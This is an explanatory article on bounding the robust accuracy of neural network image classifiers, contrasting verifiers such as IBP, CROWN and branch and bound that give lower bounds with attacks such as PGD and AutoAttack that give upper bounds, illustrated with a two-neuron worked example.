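# Bounding the robust accuracy of a neural network: verifiers from below, attacks from above

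## What is robust accuracy, and why is it reported as two numbers?

The robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly however an adversary alters them, provided the alteration stays below a fixed size. It is a basic measure in research on adversarial robustness. For most large neural networks, nobody knows its exact value, so researchers report a lower bound and an upper bound. The lower bound comes from a verifier, a program that proves that the network labels certain test inputs correctly under every allowed alteration. The share of inputs with such a proof is the lower bound. The upper bound comes from an attack, a program that searches for alterations that cause mistakes. It is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly after the attack.

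### The quantity itself

The classifiers in this field are mostly neural networks that take an image, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and compute a score for each possible label. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Many of the experiments use one of two public datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each has a test set of 10,000 images that are not used in training. Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of the test set that the network labels correctly.

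An adversarial example is an altered copy of an image that looks nearly the same as the original but that the network labels incorrectly. Researchers define "nearly the same" by choosing a way to measure distance and a limit on that distance, called the perturbation radius, ε. Under the usual measure, the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may independently move up or down by at most ε, as long as the result is still a valid image. Image files commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight steps. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, also describes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which limit the total change across the image. Robust accuracy depends on both the norm and the radius, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without them.

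The definition builds up from a single image, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, state it this way. Write x for a test image, y for its true label and f_j(x′) for the score that the network gives to label j at the image x′. The network is robust at x if

argmax_j f_j(x′) = y for every valid image x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

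For a test set of N images, the robust accuracy is then

R = (number of test images at which the network is robust) / N.

The original image lies within the radius, so a network cannot be robust at an image it mislabels, and R never exceeds standard accuracy. A larger radius adds more altered images that the network must label correctly, so it can only lower R or leave it unchanged. Because the test set is finite, R is a definite number with no sampling error. How well it carries over to new images is a separate, statistical question. The definition also takes the set of allowed alterations as given, and Tjeng and colleagues leave open which sets correspond to images that look alike to people.

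### Why the exact value is rarely available

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At a radius of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 settings if we count only whole brightness steps. This gives up to 17^3,072 altered images, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to test one by one, so an exact method has to reason about all of them together.

That reasoning is computationally hard. Most of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive value on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, so checking every combination of n units can take 2^n cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper named after the solver it introduced, showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's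 inputs and outputs. Checking robustness at one image means solving one such problem for each wrong label, to decide whether some image within the radius gives that label a score at least as high as the true label's.

NP-completeness means that a "yes" can be checked quickly once someone supplies the input, but no known algorithm finds the answer in time polynomial in the network's size in the worst case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the original proof, including a missing limit on how many digits the violating input might need. The theorem still holds, and the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Approximating the answer is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the radius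 within which a network is truly robust.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 ReLUs and hit their time limit of 1,200 seconds on only 0.31% of the test images. But verification time depends heavily on training. On two MNIST networks with the same architecture, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image for the one trained with a verifier's bounds in the loss and 136 seconds for the one trained against an attack.

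Better software has not removed the obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes six image classifiers trained with state-of-the-art methods to be easy to verify. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, so the exact robust accuracy of the six networks still could not be determined. The unanswered runs alone took about 35 days of computing.

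### Three verdicts, one of them empty

Each image gets one of three verdicts. "Proved" means the verifier has shown that the network is robust at that image. "Broken" means the verifier or an attack has found an adversarial example within the radius. "Unknown" covers every other image, including any left undecided because the verifier ran out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for an image at which the network is not robust. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it determines for every image whether the network is robust. An incomplete verifier works with a simpler set of outputs that contains everything the network can actually produce. If no wrong label scores highest anywhere in that larger set, the network is robust at that image. If one does, the network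 may never actually produce that output, and the verifier may have no answer however long it runs. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because a complete verifier under a time limit also leaves images undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, although a longer limit lets it decide more of them.

An unknown verdict does not show whether the network is robust on that image. The network may be robust there but the verifier too loose or too slow to prove it, or there may be an adversarial example that no attack has found. Some of the literature is easy to misread on this point, because many verifiers have only two outputs and "not verified" sounds like a finding that the network is not robust. Under the definitions of Li and colleagues, it means that only when the verifier is complete. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls robust images that a loose verifier fails to certify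 false negatives, and adds that their number can rise simply because training and evaluation used different kinds of bound.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports results for one network on 300 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.2. α,β-CROWN proved 245 of the images robust (81.67%), and the paper's own verifier proved 250 (83.33%). Of the same 300 images, 258 (86.00%) survived projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss. If the new verifier is sound, at least five of the images that α,β-CROWN failed to prove robust are in fact robust.

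Ladner and colleagues report that the verification competition awards ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives none for an unknown, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

### The inequality

Robust accuracy, R, is the true share of test images that are robust. Verified accuracy, V, is the share that a sound verifier proves robust. Attack accuracy, A, is the share that the network still labels correctly after a given attack. Papers usually call V "certified accuracy" and A "empirical" or "adversarial" accuracy, or name A after the attack. For instance, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks. But Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for R itself.

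The relation between the three follows from looking at one image at a time. Give each image i three marks, each either 0 or 1:

- v_i = 1 if the verifier proves robustness at image i;
- r_i = 1 if the network is in fact robust there;
- a_i = 1 if the network still gives the right label after the attack.

If v_i = 1, then r_i = 1, because the verifier is sound. If r_i = 1, then a_i = 1, because the attack can only return an image within the radius, and a robust network labels all of those correctly. So v_i ≤ r_i ≤ a_i for every image, and averaging over the test set gives

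V ≤ R ≤ A.

A robust image may lack a proof of robustness, and an image that survives one attack may fail against another. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, therefore define empirical robustness only relative to a named attack, while certified robustness holds against all attacks.

For the argument to hold, V and A must be computed for the same network, norm, radius and images. If a researcher verifies the first 500 test images but attacks all 10,000, the averages run over different sets, and V can exceed A even if both are computed correctly. The verifier must also be sound, and the attack must stay within the radius and return valid images. The attack need not be strong or the verifier tight, but these qualities determine how close V and A are.

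The gap between the two numbers, A − V, is the share of test images that the network labels correctly before any alteration but whose verdict is unknown. Each correctly labelled image is proved, broken or unknown, and soundness ensures that none is both proved and broken. V is the share of test images that are proved, and A is the share that are either proved or unknown, so subtracting V from A leaves the unknown share.

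This identity holds when A accounts for every known adversarial example, including those the verifier found. A complete verifier is also an attack, and often a good one. On the large CIFAR-10 network of Tjeng and colleagues, with a radius of 8/255, 23.48% of the images survived PGD, but only 22.71% survived once the verifier's adversarial examples were counted too. The verified accuracy was 22.40%. Comparing V with PGD accuracy alone would give a gap of 1.08 points, mostly from images for which the verifier had already found adversarial examples. Counting those examples reduces the gap to 0.31 points, the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time.

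### A worked example

Suppose a network correctly labels 850 of 1,000 test images. The verifier proves 600 of those robust, 130 have known adversarial examples, and the remaining 120 are unresolved.

| Images | Number | Count towards V | Count towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled without any alteration | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and proved | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Correct and broken | 130 | 0 | 0 |
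| Correct and unknown | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 720 |

Standard accuracy is 85%, V is 60% and A is 72%. All three are percentages of the full 1,000 images, and dividing by the 850 correctly classified images instead would give higher values for V and A. The robust accuracy is 60% if every unknown image has an adversarial example and 72% if none does. It may also be any multiple of 0.1% in between, and the counts give no reason to think the middle of the range is more likely.

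Suppose someone then runs a stronger attack and breaks 30 of the unknown images, while a better verifier proves another 50 robust. A falls to 69%, V rises to 65%, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 4. R is unchanged because the network is the same.

One of the six networks in the competition report, a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10, has a standard accuracy of 85.37% and a certified accuracy of 60.28% at a radius of 2/255. The verifier timed out on another 14.33% of the test images. Because the verifier is complete, it must have found adversarial examples for the rest of the correctly classified images, which make up 10.76% of the test set. The network's robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%.

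### When papers report error instead

Many papers, especially older ones, give error rates. Error is one minus accuracy, and subtracting from one reverses the order:

1 − A ≤ 1 − R ≤ 1 − V.

Attack error, 1 − A, is now the lower bound, and verified error, 1 − V, is the upper bound. In the worked example, the attack error is 28%, from the 150 mislabelled and 130 broken images. The verified error is 40% because it also counts the 120 unknown images as errors. It is therefore a worst-case figure, not the share of images on which an adversary is known to succeed.

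Tjeng and colleagues present their results in this form. For the CIFAR-10 network above, they give a lower bound of 77.29% on the error, from adversarial examples, and an upper bound of 77.60%, from proofs. Subtracting these from 100% gives bounds on accuracy, with the lower bound on error becoming the upper bound on accuracy and vice versa.

The bounds are also reversed in descriptions of training, which use a loss, a number that is larger when the network does worse. De Palma and colleagues explain that the loss at the point an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst loss within the radius, while the loss a verifier computes is an upper bound. When a paper refers to "the upper bound", it therefore comes from the attack if the quantity is an accuracy, and from the verifier if it is an error or a loss.

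### Evidence that anyone can check, and evidence that needs trust

The two bounds also differ in how fully an outsider can check them. Anyone with the network and the original and adversarial images can confirm that no pixel has changed by more than ε, run the adversarial image through the network and read off the label. This check does not depend on how the attack works or how good its code is. A poor attack yields an uninformative upper bound, perhaps no lower than the standard accuracy, but the bound is still true.

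The competition's organisers rely on this when two tools disagree about an instance. The tool that claims a violation has to supply the input, and the organisers run it themselves. Rounding complicates this check. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Since 2026 the input has had to meet its constraints exactly, in a fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its answer cannot overturn another tool's proof. Results very close to the boundary can still differ between machines.

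A verdict of "proved" usually comes without a record that an outsider could check. To rule out every image within the radius as a counterexample, the verifier often splits the problem into a tree of cases, and a full record of that work can be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that for Marabou, a well-known verifier, the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons. Without such a record, the reader has to trust the program. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) caution that verifiers are complicated software that may contain bugs, and that they compute with rounded numbers. Either problem can make a verifier unsound, in which case V is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

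One remedy is to have the verifier write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that users must then trust the checker, so the checker should meet a higher standard. A failed check doesn't necessarily mean the verdict is wrong, since *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes cases in which the verdict is right and only the written proof is flawed. The main practical obstacle is the size of the proofs. The best method of Isac and colleagues cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average across their benchmarks and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now a tool can earn full points for "proved" without providing a proof to check.

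## How are the two bounds computed?

Real networks are too large for anyone to follow a verifier or an attack by hand, but a two-neuron network can show how the main methods work and what their limits are.

### A network with two neurons

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate one verifier with a toy network that has a single ReLU neuron and outputs 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2). Adding a second neuron that uses the same inputs makes the example more informative, because the common verifiers then give different answers. Suppose the larger network chooses between two labels, and its margin, the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one, is

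m = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The network is right when m is positive. The adversary starts at the centre (0, 0) and may move x1 and x2 anywhere between −1 and 1, so the allowed inputs form a square of radius 1. The value c comes from a third feature that the adversary cannot change.

The test set has five inputs, all at the centre, with c equal to 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Both ReLUs output zero at the centre, so the margin there is c. The network therefore mislabels the input with c = −0.5 and labels the other four correctly, which gives a standard accuracy of 80%.

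The network subtracts a penalty P = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) from c, where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and the adversary can change only P. The network is robust at an input exactly when c is larger than the maximum of P on the square. A verifier computes an upper bound on P over the square and proves robustness for every input whose c is above that bound. An attack searches the square for a point where P is at least c.

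### Interval bound propagation

The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, using only the limits from the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, the rule is

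new midpoint = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so applying the ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x1 and x2 each have midpoint 0 and half-width 1. Then z1 and z2 each have midpoint 0 and half-width 2, so they lie in [−2, 2] and their ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2]. Adding the two upper limits gives an upper bound of 4 on P. Only c = 4.5 exceeds 4, so IBP proves robustness for one input in five, and V is 20%.

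This ceiling is too high because the two neurons cannot both reach 2 at once. Neuron z1 reaches 2 only at the input corner (1, 1), where z2 is 0, and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where z1 is 0. On a plot of one ReLU output against the other, the possible pairs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and doesn't track how the neurons vary together, so its bound covers the whole square around that triangle. The ceiling of 4 comes from the square's corner (2, 2), which no input produces. In the network of Mao and colleagues, the IBP range of 0 to 2 is exact because there is only one neuron.

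A deep network loses information in this way at every layer, and Mao and colleagues note that the error of IBP grows exponentially with depth. Gowal and colleagues avoid the loss at the last layer by algebraically subtracting the right label's score from a wrong label's score before bounding anything, so that shared terms cancel. Bounding the two scores separately would pair the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other, even when both contain the same term. They use IBP mainly in training, where a network can adapt until even these loose bounds become tight.

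### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

Linear relaxation gives a lower ceiling because it keeps each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, first compute limits l and u on the value that enters each neuron. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. A neuron with l below 0 and u above 0 is unstable, meaning that it may be on or off depending on the input. For unstable neurons, they replace the ReLU with one straight line below it and one above it:

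(u / (u − l)) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u / (u − l)) · (z − l), for z between l and u.

Both neurons in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Using it for both ReLUs gives

P ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The ceiling drops from 4 to 3. This proves c = 3.5 as well as c = 4.5, and V rises to 40%.

The improvement comes from x2 canceling when the verifier adds the formulas for z1 and z2, since any change in x2 raises one by as much as it lowers the other. IBP adds only plain intervals at that stage, so nothing can cancel.

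The ceiling is still 1 too high because the line z/2 + 1 lies above the ReLU everywhere between −2 and 2. At z = 0, the line is at 1 and the ReLU is at 0. Along the right edge of the square, where x1 = 1, P equals 2 for every value of x2, but the two lines add up to 3. A straight line that is on or above the ReLU at both −2 and 2 cannot dip below z/2 + 1 between them, so 3 is the lowest ceiling available when each neuron has its own line. This is a small instance of what Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, call the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier, which limits every method that relaxes neurons one at a time.

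### Branch and bound

Branch and bound overcomes this barrier by splitting the problem into cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes it as alternating between computing bounds and, where they are inconclusive, splitting the problem, commonly by whether one unstable neuron is on or off. The verifier then computes new bounds for each case. Within a case, the split neuron's ReLU is a straight line, equal to z if the neuron is on and to 0 if it is off. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the ReLU and the lines that replace it, and splitting the neuron reduces that area to zero.

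For the input with c = 2.5, the linear ceiling of 3 is too high, so the verifier splits on z1 and then, where necessary, on z2.

| Case | Bound on P | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| No split | (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) | 3 |
| z1 off | z2/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 on | z1 + z2/2 + 1 | 3 |
| z1 on, z2 on | z1 + z2 = 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 on, z2 off | z1 = x1 + x2 | 2 |

When z1 is off, the ceiling of 2 is below 2.5, so that case needs no further work. When z1 is on, the ceiling is still 3, so the verifier has to split again, and both resulting cases have a ceiling of 2. Every point of the square falls into one of the finished cases, so P never exceeds 2 and the network is robust at c = 2.5. V is now 60%. The ceiling of 2 is also exact, since P equals 2 at the corner (1, 1).

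The verifier needed three final cases here instead of four because one branch closed early. This kind of pruning makes the method usable on larger networks.

Branch and bound also settles c = 1.5, by finding an adversarial example. Each time Ferrari and colleagues compute a linear bound, they run the real network on the point where that bound is worst. In the example, the linear ceiling x1 + 2 is highest at x1 = 1 and doesn't depend on x2. Their rule then sets x2 to its lowest value, which gives the point (1, −1). The real penalty there is 2 and the margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the verifier finds the adversarial example before splitting any neurons.

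### Projected gradient descent

An attack works with the real network throughout and needs no bounds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at some point within the radius and repeatedly applies an update that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write essentially as

next x = Π( x + η · sign(∇L(x)) ).

L is the loss, which rises as the margin falls, and ∇L(x) is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1, 0 or −1, so every coordinate moves by the step size η or not at all. The projection Π returns the result to the allowed region. This is easy under the ℓ∞ norm, because the projection only has to move any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to the nearest limit. For images, the projection also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

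PGD can start at the original input or at a random point within the radius. In the example, starting at the original input fails because z1 and z2 are both 0 there. The ReLU has no derivative at 0, and standard software uses 0 as the derivative. The gradient is then zero, so PGD never moves and returns the original input. It finds no adversarial example for any of the four correctly labelled inputs, so A is 80%. This includes the input with c = 1.5, for which every point on the right edge of the square is an adversarial example.

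When PGD starts from a random point, the outcome depends on which neurons are on there. The two diagonals divide the square into four triangles of equal area, and PGD behaves differently in each. The table assumes that PGD takes enough steps to cross the square.

| Neurons on at the start | Direction of each step | Where PGD ends | Final P |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | (+1, 0) | Right edge | 2 |
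| z1 only | (+1, +1) | Corner (1, 1) | 2 |
| z2 only | (+1, −1) | Corner (1, −1) | 2 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | Where it started | 0 |

Suppose PGD starts at (0.2, −0.6) with a step size of 0.5. There z1 is −0.4 and z2 is 0.8, so only z2 is on. The first step leads to (0.7, −1.1), which lies outside the square, and the projection moves it to (0.7, −1). P is now 1.7, which exceeds c = 1.5, so the attack has succeeded after one step.

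A random start fails only when both neurons are off, which happens in a quarter of the square. If an attacker runs PGD from k independent random points, the chance that every run fails is (1/4)^k, or about one in a thousand for k = 5. A single success lowers A to 60%. More restarts cannot lower it further, because P never reaches 2.5.

The range that contains the robust accuracy therefore shrinks as the methods improve:

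| Verifier | Attack | V | A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | PGD from the centre | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Linear relaxation | PGD from the centre | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Branch and bound, proofs only | PGD from the centre | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Branch and bound | PGD with a successful random start | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The robust accuracy is 60% in every row. In the third row, branch and bound finds an adversarial example for c = 1.5, and counting it would close the gap without any restart.

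Restarts are less dependable on real networks. If a random start succeeds with probability p, then k restarts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In the example, p is three quarters. If p were one in a thousand, ten restarts would all fail 99% of the time, and an attacker would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of success. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much better points. They also acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network at a radius of 0.1. The network still labelled the worst image that PGD found in 200 steps and 10 restarts an "eight", but an exhaustive search found an allowed image that it labelled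 "two". The two results are compatible because random restarts show what PGD usually finds, and an adversarial example can lie in a region that PGD almost never enters.

### Verifiers for real networks

Most current verifiers build on linear relaxation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. It starts from the margin and works backwards through the network. At each ReLU, it uses the lower line if a larger output would raise the margin, and the upper line if a larger output would reduce it. When it reaches the input, it has a linear formula a·x + d that never exceeds the margin. The lowest value of that formula around an image x0 is

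a·x0 − ε‖a‖₁ + d,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The verifier has proved the image if this number is positive for every wrong label. In the two-neuron example, a is (−1, 0) and d is c − 2, which gives c − 3, the same result as before.

CROWN needs each neuron's limits l and u to draw the lines. It can compute them by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers, or take them from a faster method such as IBP. Loose limits put the lines further from the ReLU, so looseness in early layers carries over into later ones.

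The upper line has one best position, but the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 is exact when the neuron is off, and a slope of 1 is exact when it is on. The earlier method of Weng and colleagues always makes the two lines parallel, while CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, chooses the slope separately for each neuron. Both papers report the largest radius their method can prove for each image. V at a given ε comes from counting the correctly labelled images whose proved radius is at least ε. On small networks, the radii of Weng and colleagues were within a factor of two to three of the exact values from the solver Reluplex, and were computed more than 10,000 times faster. CROWN's radii were up to 26% larger than those of Weng and colleagues, and it needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

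Later verifiers adjust the slopes, usually written α, by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the search stops early, though it is looser.

α,β-CROWN combines adjustable slopes with branch and bound. The β comes from Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, who solved a problem that arises after a split. Suppose the verifier is handling the case where some neuron is on, so that z ≥ 0. Plain bound propagation still takes the minimum over all images within the radius, including those where the neuron is off and which don't belong to the case. β-CROWN subtracts β·z from the formula before taking the minimum, with β at least 0. Where z ≥ 0, this can only lower the formula, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Where z < 0, it raises the formula, so images outside the case are less likely to determine the minimum.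 For instance, the lowest value of z on [−1, 1] is −1, but the lowest value of z − β·z with β = 1 is 0, which is the correct minimum for the case z ≥ 0.

Earlier verifiers often enforced such conditions with general-purpose linear programming solvers. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with those solvers, partly because it runs well on graphics processors. The conditions also matter for completeness. Ferrari and colleagues point out that once every ReLU is split, the network is linear within each case, but the bounds are exact only if the verifier also enforces the conditions that define the case. This argument requires piecewise linear activation functions, so it doesn't extend to smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

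Ferrari and colleagues built MN-BaB, another complete verifier, which adds constraints on several neurons at once. In the two-neuron example, such a constraint could be ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 2. This describes the edge of the triangle that IBP misses, and it would be enough to prove c = 2.5 without any split. These constraints take longer to compute and enforce, but they can greatly reduce the number of cases.

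The effect of each component was measured on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, at a radius of 1/255. The network, ResNet6-A, has 10,340 ReLUs and was trained against an attack.

| Method | V | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron lines, no splitting | 30% | 0.4 s |
| Multi-neuron constraints, no splitting | 39% | 13.2 s |
| Single-neuron lines with splitting | 42% | 247.1 s |
| Full MN-BaB | 55% | 170.7 s |

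The network labelled 84 of the images correctly and 75 survived the attack, so even the full method left 20 images unknown. V still rose by 25 points, and as in the two-neuron example, the network itself had not changed. The full method was also faster than splitting with single-neuron lines, because tighter bounds close more branches early.

Some of the gain in the last row came from the choice of which neuron to split next. The order makes no difference in the small example because its two neurons are symmetric. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, a poor choice produces two cases that are hardly easier than the original. MN-BaB scores each neuron by how strongly the multi-neuron constraints that currently limit the bound depend on it, then divides the score by the estimated amount of computation the split requires. On ResNet6-A and a more heavily regularised network of the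 same design, the multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of cases by two to three orders of magnitude. The scoring rule alone reduced it by a further one to two orders of magnitude compared with an earlier rule.

### What a time limit does to a complete verifier

In practice, researchers give a complete verifier a time limit per image. Ferrari and colleagues used limits of 360 to 2,000 seconds, depending on the network, and Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

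In the two-neuron example, if the verifier runs out of time after its first split on the input with c = 2.5, the ceiling is 2 with z1 off but still 3 with z1 on. The ceiling for the whole square is the higher of the two, 3, so the verdict is "unknown". V stays at 40%, and branch and bound has proved no more inputs than linear relaxation did.

If the verifier is interrupted, its result is still sound, because each bound holds whether or not the verifier splits further. Wang and colleagues use this by deliberately stopping branch and bound early and treating it as an incomplete verifier. Under a time limit, V depends on the limit and the computer's speed as well as the network, so two papers can report different values of V for the same network and both be correct.

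Researchers also have to decide how to count images on which the solver times out. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image and, if it timed out, tried a linear relaxation. If that also failed, they counted the image as attackable, and they warned that this might make their verified error higher than the exact error.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, had too many training configurations to compare to run a complete verifier on each one. They used an incomplete verifier, which takes less compute, during the search and a complete verifier only for the final assessment.

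### AutoAttack

The researcher must choose PGD's settings, and poor choices make a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size and the usual loss function as two causes of failure. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network.

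Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the allowed region, and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the previous check. The search therefore begins widely and narrows around the best point as the steps shrink.

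The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the standard loss in training, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the right label approaches 1. If the probability is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and the attack stalls, much as PGD did at the centre of the square. A network can reach this state merely by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which changes none of its labels. The other version uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the problem, the difference of logits ratio:

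DLR = −(f_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where f_y is the score of the right label. Multiplying every score by the same constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at nine wrong labels in turn.

One tested CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. Using only the cross-entropy version would have given an upper bound on robust accuracy almost as high as the standard accuracy.

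Of the other two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the label, then compares its size with the radius. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the network's output scores, not gradients, so a zero gradient cannot stop it. In the two-neuron example, a random search could leave the quarter of the square where PGD gets stuck. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, but it was the strongest on none of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8/255.

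Fixed settings make results from different papers easier to compare, but they also limit how much each attack can search. Auto-PGD and FAB take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. For one network, AutoAttack gave an accuracy of 52.84%, slightly above the 52.81% that the network's developers had already reported using PGD with 180 restarts, which took much more computation.

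### Pooling proofs and pooling attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if at least one of its four attacks succeeds. This is legitimate because a single adversarial example is enough to show that the network is not robust at that image, whichever attack found it. A is then the share of images that survive all the attacks, and it can be lower than the figure for any one of them. On a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 with a standard accuracy of 79.28%, Croce and Hein found the following:

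| Attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four pooled | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images, and Square Attack broke far more than any other attack. The pooled figure is 1.94 points below Square Attack's because other attacks broke some images that Square Attack missed. Adding a weak attack to the pool takes more computing time but can never raise A.

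The same reasoning applies to verifiers. If a sound verifier proves that the network is robust on an image, the proof holds even if other verifiers return "unknown". Researchers can therefore count every image proved by at least one sound verifier, which makes V at least as high as the best individual figure. This gains nothing in the two-neuron example, because linear relaxation proves everything that IBP proves, but real verifiers have different strengths. Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with ERAN, which combines multi-neuron constraints with a partial mixed-integer encoding of the network, on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. On one network, ERAN proved 78.6% of the images and the better version of MN-BaB 78.3%. On another, ERAN proved 0.5% and MN-BaB 19.2%.

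Pooling requires the verdict for each image, but papers usually publish only totals. Two verifiers that each prove half of a test set may have proved the same images or different ones, so a reader with only totals can safely use only the highest V and the lowest A. These are sometimes nearly as informative as the pooled bounds. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, the better of two verifiers proved 250 of 300 MNIST digits robust, and 258 survived PGD. If both verifiers are sound, their pooled V is therefore between 83.33% and 86.00%.

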